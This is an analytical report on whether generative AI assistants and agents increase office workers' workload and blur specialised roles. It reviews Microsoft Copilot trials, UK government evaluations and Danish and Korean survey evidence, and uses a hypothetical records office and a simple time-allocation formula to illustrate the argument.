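# AI in administrative work: its effects on workload and specialised roles

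## Administrative work and the two claims about AI

Administrative work is the correspondence, record-keeping, scheduling, reporting, form processing and coordination that keep an organisation running, whoever does it. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, organisations have used generative AI (software that produces text and other content on request) for a growing part of this work. Staff use it to draft letters, summarise meetings, process records and answer routine queries. Two claims about the effects recur. The first is that automating such tasks adds to people's work. The second is that it blurs the line between specialised roles, so that people regularly do tasks that used to be someone else's.

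The United States had about 3.45 million jobs for secretaries and administrative assistants in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*. Their duties range from answering telephones and scheduling appointments to preparing invoices and basic bookkeeping. The bureau's table *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists another 2.6 million general office clerks in 2025.

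People with other job titles also do a good deal of the administrative work. Middle managers spend 18% of their working time on it, according to a 2022 survey of 706 of them in McKinsey's *Stop wasting your most precious resource* (2023). Fortune (2025) reported a Deloitte figure of nearly 40% of a manager's day, but that includes dealing with last-minute problems. US doctors worked an average of 57.8 hours a week in 2024, according to Berg's *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home* (2025). Administrative tasks such as insurance forms and meetings took 7.3 of those hours. Another 13 went on indirect patient care, which covers documentation and referrals but also reading test results. Administrative work therefore takes about an eighth of a doctor's week, or up to about a third if indirect patient care is counted.

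The largest estimate comes from the National Academies' *Reducing Administrative Workload to Strengthen Competitiveness and Productivity of U.S. Research* (2025), which reports that academic researchers in the United States spend more than 40% of their federally funded research time on administrative and regulatory matters. Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* traces the number to a survey of more than 11,000 researchers, which found that the burden came from the many requirements of many agencies and offices rather than from a few terrible tasks. A tool that speeds up one form would therefore leave most of the burden in place.

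Teachers spend a relatively small share of their working time on administration, about 6% on average across countries in the OECD's *The demands of teaching*, yet about half name excessive administrative work as a source of stress.

### A records office

Suppose a public records office has three staff. A clerk logs requests for copies of documents, writes the replies and keeps the files. A finance specialist handles fees, refunds and the monthly accounts. A manager draws up the rota, settles disputed cases and reports to head office.

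A *task* is one kind of activity within a job, such as drafting a reply. A *role* is the bundle of tasks that goes with one post. Economists increasingly describe production in terms of tasks. *Tasks at Work* (2026), for example, treats making anything as completing a set of tasks, and considers which workers or machines perform each one. This approach suits AI because AI may take over a clerk's drafting while she still answers the telephone and deals with angry visitors at the counter.

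*Workload* is the total time and effort that a person's tasks demand. If a clerk goes from 40 letters a day to 60 with the same hours and effort, her output has risen by half but her workload is unchanged. *Work intensity* is how fast a person must work and how many demands she must handle at once. If the 60 letters leave no gaps between them and the telephone keeps ringing, her day has become more intense even though she works the same hours. Some of those gaps were *on-the-job leisure*, time at work that she did not spend working, and a timesheet would not show their loss.

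The OECD makes much the same distinction between hours and intensity, and its figures on teachers show that stress from administrative work can rise even when the time spent on it does not. Since 2018, this stress has risen in 18 education systems, but time spent on administrative work rose in only nine of them.

*Specialisation* is the concentration of one kind of task in the hands of particular people. For example, all refunds go to the finance specialist, who knows the rules and does them quickly. But each *handover* creates extra work, because the clerk has to explain the case, transfer the file and check the result before she writes to the customer. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) treats the boundaries of jobs as a balance between the gains from dividing work finely and the extra work of separating activities that someone must later put back together. AI can change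 this balance by making some tasks or handovers easier.

If an AI assistant helps the clerk work out a simple refund in a few minutes, she may stop passing such refunds on. This is called *task expansion*, which means that a person takes on an additional kind of task because AI makes it feasible. *Role blurring* means that people regularly do tasks that used to belong to another role.

### What AI does in the office

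Most AI in offices so far has been chat assistants. A clerk pastes in a letter and asks for a reply, or a manager asks for a summary of a meeting. Related software extracts names, dates and amounts from scanned forms and routes each incoming request to the right desk. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations in which writing was the main work-related use.

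More recently, offices have begun to use agents, which *From Tool to Agent* (2026) defines as systems that act toward goals with varying degrees of autonomy from human oversight. An agent in the records office could take a request from the inbox, find the file, calculate the fee, raise the invoice and prepare the reply, leaving the clerk to approve the finished case or deal with exceptions. The same paper distinguishes AI that helps a worker who makes the final decision from AI that makes the decision and leaves the worker to explain it to the customer. Explaining decisions made by AI is a new task for the staff who answer the telephone.

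Forecasts about office jobs often rest on *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of a task or job AI could do. Clerical workers rank near the top of such estimates. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), reporting on work by the International Labour Organization, put them among those at highest risk of seeing their roles radically transformed. But exposure does not measure actual use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combine three theoretical scores with two based on real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Even those two do not directly measure whether people in a given occupation used AI on the job, and the Bureau warns that exposure does not imply job losses or productivity gains. Staff may use AI for much less than it could do. In a survey of more than 3,400 workers at 28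 Australian universities, which Times Higher Education covered in 2024, very few used generative AI to relieve themselves of routine tasks.

### Two claims and an opposing expectation

The first claim is that after automation, the people who remain have a larger workload or a more intense day. The second is that specialised roles blur. Either can be true without the other. If the clerk drafts letters twice as fast, but her manager doubles her quota and she also has to check every draft for errors, her workload grows and nobody's role changes. If she instead uses the time she saves on drafting to do the simple refunds, the roles blur, but she works no harder than before and the finance specialist has less to do. Both claims are true if the office then cuts the finance post and the clerk has to handle all the refunds, including the difficult ones, on top of her letters.

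Office roles began to blur before generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that technology, including AI, lets staff in many organisations prepare their own documents without a secretary, and that many managers now do tasks that executive secretaries and assistants used to do. This supports the second claim but does not settle the first, because the Bureau gives no figures there on how the managers' hours changed.

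The expectation that AI will free up time and improve jobs runs counter to both claims. The World Economic Forum's *How AI agents are revolutionizing administration for businesses* describes agents that match invoices to ledger entries, check payroll data against employment contracts and fill in hospital systems from patient intake forms. It predicts that skilled staff will then move to decisions, creativity and strategy, and that burnout will fall. An HR manager who used to reconcile spreadsheets, for example, would work on keeping good employees instead. This is a reasonable hope, and it would make the change in roles a promotion. But the figures behind it come from Nova Mundi, a firm that helps companies find things to automate. It collected more than 90 tasks that over 60 companies wanted to automate, and classed 63% of them as repetitive administration. These figures don't show what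 staff did after any automation.

The time AI saves may also lead to job cuts. In Times Higher Education's *‘Painful job losses likely’ as AI fills university admin roles* (2025), the policy researcher Ant Bagshaw called reports, agendas, policies and minutes "ripe" for generative AI and expected fewer jobs as a result. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects US office and administrative support employment to fall by 4.0%, or 752,100 jobs, between 2025 and 2035, partly because of automation tools that include AI. Two readers who commented on the Times Higher Education article expressed the two rival claims. One said that quicker agendas and minutes would leave everyone time for more meetings, and the other wanted to cut administrative staff because academics with AI could do much of their work.

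When AI saves an hour on a letter, the clerk may get some rest, the customer a faster reply, the manager extra output or the employer a smaller wage bill. It may also create an hour of work for somebody else, such as the person who has to read the additional letters. One version of the first claim is that *proficient users*, workers who get markedly more from AI than colleagues with the same tools, may end up with extra work as a result.

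### A warning from UK academics in 2023

An early statement of the first claim came from universities, in *Generative AI and the Automating of Academia* (Watermeyer, Phipps and colleagues, 2023). The paper is based on an online survey that opened in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, and ran for two months. Of the 428 people who replied, 284 identified as academics, and the paper analyses only their answers. Just over half (51.5%) used generative AI for work, and 83.2% expected to use it more. A larger share (72.3%) thought it was changing how they worked, so some respondents reported a change without using the tools themselves.

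Many welcomed the relief. One senior lecturer said AI took "some of the pain out of admin", meaning health and safety paperwork, ethics forms and summaries of reports. Others were worried, including a professor who feared that the tools would become essential for coping with the workload and that "we are simply expected to produce more outputs in ever shorter time". In Times Higher Education's *AI will add to ‘academic drudgery’ without ‘violent awakening’* (2023), Richard Watermeyer said some respondents saw a risk that university managers would notice the time saved on routine tasks and find more for staff to do. He expected further administrative obligations to fill that time and called AI "a driver of further work intensification".

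The answers support a somewhat different story. The most striking case of extra work is a professor who had submitted four grant applications in the previous 12 months and then 12 in six months, a sixfold increase in the monthly rate. The professor chose to produce this extra research output and was pleased about it. Watermeyer, Lanclos and Phipps (2024), in *If generative AI is saving academics time*, later wrote that respondents talked almost exclusively about productivity and meeting performance demands, and that there was little evidence of anyone using the time to slow down. One academic manager did keep the saved time. The manager paid a subcontractor £100 a week to handle basic administration, with AI polishing the English of the replies, and spent the two days this freed each week on private consultancy.

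The survey is weak evidence for the first claim. It recruited people through mailing lists and social media, so those with strong feelings about AI may well have been more likely to answer, and Watermeyer and colleagues call it no more than a snapshot. It did not track anyone's hours before and after they took up AI. The researchers also set aside the replies of professional services staff for separate analysis, though these staff would presumably have to prepare budgets for and process 12 grant applications where there used to be two. The survey is better read as a clear early prediction with a plausible mechanism: where managers or competitors set the pace, they can claim the saved time before the worker does.

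### Four kinds of evidence

Testing that prediction takes other methods. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which workers get an AI tool, then compare the two groups. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference too large to be luck must come from access to the tool. Trials are therefore the best way to learn whether letters take less time, but they are worse at showing what happens to roles. If the records office gives its clerk an AI assistant for three months, the manager has little reason to change the finance specialist's job. Trials can also miss extra work outside the group under study, such as reading the longer emails that other departments now receive.

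A second method compares changes over time among people or firms that adopt AI with changes among those that do not. It can cover whole labour markets and several years, but adoption is not random. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) lists some ways adopters probably differ from the start: their occupations may already be going digital, their firms may be investing in new processes, or they may have more say over their own tasks. Any of these could change a job even without AI. Researchers try to address this by finding differences in exposure that are unrelated to such trends, and the reliability of the comparison depends on how well they succeed.

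Surveys can cover thousands of workplaces cheaply, and they are the obvious way to learn about stress or about tasks that computers don't log. But people remember poorly and guess at causes. When the OECD asks teachers for their total weekly hours and then for the hours they spend on each task, the task hours can add up to more than the total.

The choice of method can change the findings. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) in which about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks because of AI, and 17% did where employers actively promoted it. It also cites an experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), in which access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside the Office programs, cut the time workers spent on email but did not change the quantity or mix of their tasks. These findings may both be right, since new tasks for 8% of users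 would barely change an average. The Danish study also relied on users' own judgment of what AI had caused.

Workplace observation is the slowest method, because researchers spend weeks or months in an organisation, watching and interviewing people. They can notice things that logs and questionnaires would miss, such as a clerk who quietly starts doing refunds or a colleague who interrupts her for help with a prompt. Such studies can establish that a mechanism exists and how it works step by step. However, they usually cover one or a few sites, often with no comparison group, so they cannot establish how common the mechanism is or how much of the change is due to AI.

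The age of the evidence is a problem for every method. Field studies take a long time to run and publish, and most of those available concern the chat assistants of 2023 to 2025, which drafted text on request. An agent that handles a case from the first email to the invoice leaves people with different tasks, so findings about drafting time may not apply to it.

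## How much time AI saves on office tasks

The best measurements of time saved in ordinary offices come from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft was then selling each firm no more than 300 licences. Each firm put forward at least twice as many workers as it had licences to assign at random. Half of the workers in the study received Copilot for six months and could choose whether to use it. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, which has an interest in the result, though random assignment makes that interest less likely to have biased it.

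Dillon and colleagues took their figures from activity logs, which record when somebody opens an email, joins a meeting or edits a document. The logs did not show what anyone wrote, so the trial did not measure quality. Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email, more than a quarter of a typical working week. Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%. Across everyone who received a licence, the fall was 1.3 hours, or 11%. Regular users still replied to about as many conversations as workers without Copilot, and about as quickly. They also had nearly four more hours a week in email-free stretches of at least 30 minutes, and spent about 50 minutes less on email outside their usual hours.

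### Why the trial has two figures

In a trial by Dillon and colleagues, workers who received a Copilot licence saved an average of 1.3 hours a week, although 10% never opened Copilot and the median worker used it in 39% of the weeks. The estimated saving for workers whom a licence turned into regular users was about 3.6 hours a week. Dillon and colleagues in effect divided the average saving by the share of workers in this group, rather than comparing regular users with everybody else, because regular users were not a random group. The two published figures imply that the share was about 36%. The calculation assumes that these workers made all the savings.

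This calculation assumes that occasional use saves nothing. If somebody who opens Copilot one week in three also saves a little time, the method attributes her saving to the regular users, and 3.6 hours is too high. An office manager who buys a licence for everybody can expect closer to 1.3 hours per person, at least at first. That figure would vary between offices, since average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted her use better than the amount of email, meeting and document work she did before the trial.

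The definition of "time on email" matters even more than the definition of a user. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same trial and was published four months earlier, when the trial covered 56 firms. It counted only the time workers spent reading emails, which came to 2.8 hours a week. On this measure, having a licence saved 12 minutes a week, and actually using Copilot saved about half an hour.

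The narrow measure leaves out writing, which Copilot also helps with. But the broad measure probably includes too much, because it treats email as one continuous session unless 15 minutes pass without the worker opening a message. A clerk who opens one email at 9:00 and the next at 9:12 therefore logs 12 minutes of email, even if she spent ten of them filing. If Copilot leads her to deal with her inbox in one go, her logged email time falls by more than she has saved. This may have happened in the trial, since regular users did condense their email into fewer sessions. Based on this trial, the best available, the true saving for a regular user is probably between half an hour and 3.6 hours a week.

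### Email changed but meetings did not

Workers used Copilot most in Teams, Microsoft's online meeting program, mainly to transcribe and summarise meetings. Yet they spent as long in meetings as before, a little over five hours a week. Their time in Word did not change significantly either.

Dillon and colleagues think Copilot didn't reduce meeting time because doing so takes coordination. A clerk can decide by herself to read a summary of a long email thread, but she needs other people to agree before the Monday meeting can be cut from an hour to 30 minutes or the finance specialist stops sending her a weekly report. People with Copilot were slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which is one of the few ways to spend less time in meetings without others' agreement. The researchers also considered whether Copilot made meetings more useful, so that teams moved more work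 into them and cancelled out any saving. That should have changed the kinds of meeting people attended, but those changed very little.

I find no reason in the data to reject this account, but the trial could not test it properly.

The median worker had only one close colleague with a licence. Dillon et al. compared workers with more and fewer licensed colleagues and found no significant difference in meeting time, but even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average. Shared documents also don't fully fit that explanation, because they involve other people and yet regular users finished them about 25% sooner, or three days out of twelve. Those three days are elapsed time from first edit to near-completion, so people did not necessarily work three days less.

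### Three UK government trials

The UK government evaluated the same product between autumn 2024 and spring 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 licences in 12 organisations. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 head-office staff. The three evaluations are not independent, because both departments took part in the cross-government trial. All three base their main results on staff estimates.

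| Trial | Who answered | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 users | Own estimate of time saved per day, in bands | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 300 licence holders | One-week diary of each task, with a guess at the time it would have taken without Copilot | From 1.3 hours saved per drafted document to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task |
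| Department for Work and Pensions | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | Reported daily time on eight kinds of task, compared between the groups | 19 minutes a day, averaged over the eight kinds of task |

A saving of 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 working days a year, but 17% of users noticed no clear saving. The Government Digital Service's study had no comparison group.

In its diary study, the Department for Business and Trade asked people whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task without it. If they had discarded the output, or had taken on the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as a loss. This adjustment reduced the average saving on drafting a document only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3. For data analysis the saving fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and for generating images a saving of 1.5 hours became a loss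 of half an hour. The adjustment is strict, because an extra task may be worth doing, but it shows that some of the time people report saving on one task goes into other tasks they take on only because they have Copilot.

The department also timed 11 people on set exercises, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised two reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others, and scored better on accuracy. They made a slide in 11 minutes instead of 18, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others' got full marks. On a spreadsheet exercise they were both slower and less accurate. The department concluded that reporting bias had little effect on its diary results, but 11 people are too few to support that conclusion, especially since the spreadsheet results contradicted the diaries.

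The Department for Work and Pensions was the only one of the three to survey a large comparison group. It asked both users and non-users how long they spent each day on tasks such as writing emails and searching for information, so its main result did not rely on people guessing how much time they saved. That result, 19 minutes a day, is the average difference per task across eight tasks. The differences ranged from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and they add up to more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them over an hour.

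The raw difference between the groups was also only 10 minutes. It rose to 19 when the department adjusted for interest in AI, reasoning that enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway. That is possible, but users described their initial interest after months with Copilot, and a good experience may have affected how they remembered it.

### Administrative and scientific staff

People whose whole job is administrative work barely appear in these trials. Where firms in the Microsoft trial supplied job details, participants were generally analysts, project managers and professional service staff. The Department for Work and Pensions left out front-line staff such as those in Jobcentres. Only 14 replies to the cross-government survey came from the civil service's most junior administrative grade.

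In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026) separate administrative from scientific staff. They surveyed employees of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation that gave 550 people Copilot in May 2024. Replies came from 40 administrative and 66 scientific staff in late 2024, and from 39 administrative and 51 scientific staff in spring 2025. Respondents rated statements on a scale from −3 to +3, including that Copilot reduced their workload and that it helped them finish tasks faster.

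At first, administrative staff found Copilot more useful than scientists did, with average ratings of 0.94 and 0.42. They also had a higher opinion of its output. A few months later, the usefulness ratings had risen to 1.35 and 1.09, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. Schmidt and colleagues think the scientists learned where Copilot helped. But few people answered both surveys, so disappointed scientists may have stopped replying. Microsoft also updated Copilot eight times over the period, which may have raised the ratings.

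Both groups gave their best ratings to structured work with text, such as finding information and drafting, and saw almost no value in Copilot for networking. Similarly, staff interviewed by the Department for Business and Trade thought Copilot suited roles with a heavy administrative burden and was less useful in legal and policy work, where exact wording and context matter. It is reasonable to guess from this that clerks save at least as much time as analysts, but a rating such as 1.35 can't be converted into minutes to confirm it.

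### Why reported savings can exceed measured ones

To report a time saving, people have to estimate how long the task would have taken without AI. These estimates can differ widely from timed results, as they did for emails. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, people reported saving 0.2 hours, or about 12 minutes, per email. In its timed exercise, people with Copilot finished an email 13 seconds sooner, and the whole exercise took less than eight minutes with or without it. Some of this gap may be real, since people may use Copilot mainly for long or awkward emails. The exercise also had only five participants. Even so, 12 minutes is a lot to save on a typical email.

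The people who reply to surveys also differ from those who don't. In the cross-government trial, usage data showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used Copilot in the previous 30 days, but only 2% of survey respondents said they had not used it. The two measures differ, but the survey very likely missed many of the people who saved no time. Those who did reply may have overstated their savings. The Department for Work and Pensions warns that enthusiasm for the trial, or a wish to keep the licence, may have influenced answers about time saved.

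AI can save a lot of time on one task but little over a week if people seldom use it for that task. For example, an official who saves 1.3 hours on a briefing saves that time only on days when she writes one. Licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade averaged just over one Copilot action per working day.

Logs can also overstate savings. If a worker asks Copilot's separate chat window what is in her inbox, the time she spends there may not count as email time. Reported savings are also not always higher than logged ones. Across everyone with a licence, the Microsoft trial's broad measure gives a saving of about a quarter of an hour a day on email alone, which is roughly comparable to the 26 minutes civil servants reported for all tasks. The narrow measure gives between two and three minutes. A reported saving is therefore best treated as evidence that people find the tool helpful,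 and only as a rough estimate of the minutes saved.

### From assistants to agents

All these trials tested assistants, not agents. Microsoft added agents to Copilot partway through the cross-government trial, but the Government Digital Service left them out of its analysis. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agent systems, treats updating a workbook, making the matching changes to business records and getting approval before publication as parts of a single delegated task. Minutes saved per email would be a poor measure of the time saved on such a task. It would be more useful to compare the hours people used to spend on the whole task with the hours they now spend giving instructions, supervising, correcting and approving.

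Researchers have begun to study this kind of work in real workplaces. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For 17 days in August 2024, workers in the treatment group supervised an agent that handled some customer chats and answered the rest themselves. Alibaba counted both kinds of chat equally when it assessed workload. This could distort the measure, because supervising a chat may take much less effort than conducting one, or may interrupt the worker at a bad moment. Customer chats are also narrower than most office work, and the agent dates from the same period as the assistants above.

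More recent evidence mostly concerns how people use AI and what it can do, rather than how much time it saves. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, which began as a tool for programmers. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside software development. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In June 2026, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025. Most of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, and its staff are not typical office workers. The increase in output also doesn't show whether legal staff saved time. They could have finished their work sooner, attempted much more of it, or produced much more text for others to read.

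*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests people and AI agents in the same simulated office, with an inbox, documents, deadlines and computer-played colleagues, and grades both against the same checks. In one part of the study, 33 people each did three tasks with an AI assistant. This comparison can show whether an agent can complete office work, but it can't measure how many hours a real office saves, where staff must also decide which cases to hand over and answer for the mistakes.

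The size of the time savings found from 2023 to 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much time current agents save. The poor results for spreadsheets, slides and scheduling are probably the most out of date, since developers have built agents specifically for such work. The problems with self-reports will persist because people still have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. The difference between email and meetings may well persist too, because an agent can write the agenda but colleagues still have to agree to shorten the meeting. Coordination could matter even more with agents than it did with AI assistants. Before an agent in the records office can raise an invoice, somebody has to give it access to the accounts, and the clerk, the finance specialist and the manager have to agree on who approves its actions.

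## What workers do with the time saved

A clerk who saves an hour on letters can write more letters, take more care over each one, turn to other tasks such as filing, rest at her desk, or go home earlier. Her workload falls only if she rests or goes home. She may not get to choose, because her manager can set a higher quota and the public can send in more requests.

### When faster work adds up to more work

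Suppose a clerk writes 40 letters a week at 15 minutes each, which takes 10 hours. If AI cuts the time to 9 minutes per letter, the same 40 letters take 6 hours. She would spend more time on letters than before only if she had to write at least 67 a week, about two-thirds more. If her manager doubled the quota to 80, for example, the letters would take 12 hours.

The general rule needs a little algebra. Let *t* be the time per item, and suppose the volume of items is k × t⁻ᵉ. Here *k* is a constant that sets the starting volume, and *e* measures how strongly volume responds to speed: when *t* falls by 1%, volume rises by about *e* per cent. Total time is the volume multiplied by the time per item:

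k × t⁻ᵉ × t = k × t¹⁻ᵉ

When *t* falls, total time also falls if *e* is below 1 and rises if *e* is above 1. If *e* is exactly 1, the extra volume uses up the whole saving and total time stays the same.

| Value of *e* | Letters a week at 9 minutes each | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 6 hours |
| 0.5 | 52 | 7.7 hours |
| 1 | 67 | 10 hours |
| 1.5 | 86 | 12.9 hours |

The value of *e* depends on what was limiting the volume. If the clerk only answers requests from the public, the number of letters depends on how many people write in, and *e* is close to 0. It is higher for work that people used to skip because it took too long, such as reminders about small unpaid fees. Grant applications may be another example. One professor in the 2023 survey of UK academics was submitting them at six times the old rate, so the total time spent on them went up unless each one took a sixth of the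 old time or less.

The formula covers only one task, so it isn't enough to settle the first claim. If *e* is 0 for letters but the manager replaces the four hours saved with five hours of refund work, the clerk's workload still rises. The formula also measures time but not effort, and writing 67 letters in 10 hours may be more tiring than writing 40. If the clerk uses the time to write better letters, *t* falls by less.

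Large time savings are harder to fill with more of the same task. If an AI agent wrote the letters and the clerk spent 90 seconds approving each one, she would need 400 letters a week to fill her 10 hours. Few records offices would receive ten times as many requests just because they replied faster. Most of the saved time would have to go to other tasks, rest or shorter hours, or the office would need fewer clerks.

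### What Danish workers said

The most thorough evidence on what workers do with saved time comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces completed the survey in late 2024, about a quarter of them office clerks. The researchers then linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

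People who had used chatbots at work estimated that they saved an average of about 3% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Office clerks estimated 2.2%, or about 53 minutes. Among users who saved any time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks, 29% on more of the same task, 7% on extra breaks and 6% on leisure. The clerks' answers were almost the same, with 86% choosing other tasks and about 5% each choosing breaks and leisure.

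Respondents could tick several answers, so although 85% ticked "other tasks", the share of the saved time that went there could be much higher or lower. A clerk who spends ten minutes of her saved hour on filing and the rest on a coffee break could tick both boxes. The question was also about what people *expected* to do if AI saved them time, although Humlum and Vestergaard treat the answers as reports of what people did. Better quality was not an option, but in a separate question 53% of users said that chatbots had improved their work, so some of the saved time may have gone into quality.

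Users in the same survey were also asked whether AI chatbots had increased their workload, which bears more directly on the first claim. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, only about 12% said yes. About 5% reported more of the same tasks and 8% reported new kinds of task. The share with new tasks was higher, at about 17%, where employers promoted AI. Training was more strongly associated with new tasks than encouragement was. The estimates imply that about 16% of users had new tasks in workplaces that only offered training, compared with 12% in those that only encouraged use.

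Most users expected to put the saved time into other tasks, and most also said their workload had not grown. These answers are compatible, because a clerk who saves an hour on letters and spends it on filing she used to leave undone is as busy as before.

Some of the new tasks may not be additional work. About 42% of those that involved AI consisted of generating content, such as drafting routine emails with a chatbot. A clerk who already wrote those emails is doing the same task in a new way. Roughly another 35% consisted of reviewing AI output or checking that its use followed the rules, which is more plausibly additional work. A minority of new tasks did not involve AI, and some people said they had taken over work because they now had time for it. Users who reported saving more time were also more likely to report new tasks, as one would expect if tasks go to people who have time for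 them.

About 4% of workers who did not use chatbots reported that chatbots had created more work for them. Among teachers who had never used them, the figure was 10%, mostly because they had to deal with students' use of AI.

### Paid hours and pay

The official records provide a check that does not rely on memory. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with people in the same occupation who did not use chatbots and whose employers did not encourage them to. They measured how the gap between the groups changed after ChatGPT appeared, adjusting for age, sex and experience. The change matters because users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than the comparison group, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed.

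By the end of 2024, neither pay nor recorded hours had changed detectably. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction, which for hours is about 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used records up to June 2024 and ruled out effects larger than 1%. Users who said that chatbots had increased their workload were not paid more for it.

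Users probably didn't reduce their paid hours, because the study should have detected a reduction if they had taken the whole 3% saving that way. The result is less informative about clerks, because their average saving was close to the 2% limit and the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. The records also don't show what people did during their paid hours. A clerk who spends half an hour reading the newspaper would have the same recorded hours as one who spends it on refunds, and probably the same as one who does unpaid work at home in the evening. Other evidence is therefore needed to show whether working days become longer or more intense.

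The comparison would also miss any change that affected users and non-users equally, such as everybody receiving more email. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects on hours were small, partly because the 11 occupations together kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark.

### Moves into clerical jobs

Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, the one difference between the groups that appears in the records. By December 2024, users had increased the time they worked in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job, compared with non-users. This is roughly the increase expected if an extra four in every hundred users had switched. The pattern was strongest for moves into IT support and also appeared, less strongly, for moves into office clerk jobs.

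Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help newcomers with skills they lack, most easily in jobs where people can choose their own tools and need no formal qualification. Clerical work fits that description. A new clerk who has never written an official refusal can ask a chatbot for a draft, while a new accountant still needs years of education. The researchers found no such effect for accountants or teachers.

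The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that people who have just changed jobs find chatbots especially useful. It can't show that AI increased the overall flow of people into clerical work, because the survey only reached people who already held one of the 11 kinds of job in June 2024 and so missed anyone who had left clerical work for a job outside the 11. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched occupations than for other employed Danes, but most of the comparison group hadn't switched, and a change of occupation often brings a pay rise anyway.

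### More rest in Korea

A survey by two economists at the Bank of Korea suggests that workers use the time saved to rest. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, analysed answers collected in May and June 2025 from 5,512 Korean workers in all kinds of jobs. Respondents reported their weekly hours at work and how many of those hours they spent working, excluding breaks and idle time. They then chose their main tasks and estimated how AI had changed the time each one took. They also estimated their output on each task, with output before AI set at 100.

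Among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week. About half reported no change, and a few said AI had added time. There was almost no linear relationship between time saved and increases in output (a correlation of 0.008). The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure.

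They explain this with a model in which employees often have fixed output quotas. A salaried clerk who has finished her quota of 40 letters gains nothing from writing a 41st, so she slows down. In the formula, *e* is 0 and she keeps the saved time. Consistent with this, job satisfaction rose more among people who saved more time, even after allowing for changes in output.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. In a 40-hour week, 1.3 percentage points is about half an hour, or roughly a third of the reported saving. The other hour must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to other tasks or a shorter day.

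The near-zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because workers who use the time saved to produce more may report saving none. Two clerks might both cut their time per letter from 15 minutes to 9. One still writes 40 letters and reports that she saves four hours and produces the same amount. The other now writes 67 letters and reports that she saves no time and produces 67% more. A mixture of such workers could yield a correlation near zero even if many had increased their output.

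Some respondents may also have misunderstood the output question. More than a third of users (36.1%) said their output had fallen since they started using AI. About 40% of them said they were not yet used to the tools, which may explain some of the falls. But some may have reported the share of the work that AI left for them to do instead of their output. Random errors of this kind would also push the correlation towards zero.

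### Who turns saved time into output

Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026), in *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?"), reanalysed the same survey to see whether some groups were more likely to turn saved time into output. The clearest difference was that, for each percentage point of time saved, self-employed people reported about one percentage point more output growth than employees. Professionals reported 0.7 points more than clerical staff, people under 40 about 0.6 more than those aged 50 to 64, and the heavier half of AI users 0.5 more than the lighter half.

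Differences in rewards could explain this pattern. A self-employed bookkeeper who saves an hour can take on another client and keep the fee, while a clerk on a fixed salary gets nothing for writing extra letters unless her manager notices and rewards them. Professionals may also have more freedom to reorganise their work. However, these differences between groups don't show that output rose one-for-one with time saved in any of them. The differences between heavy and light users could also arise because people with plenty of extra work to do use AI more.

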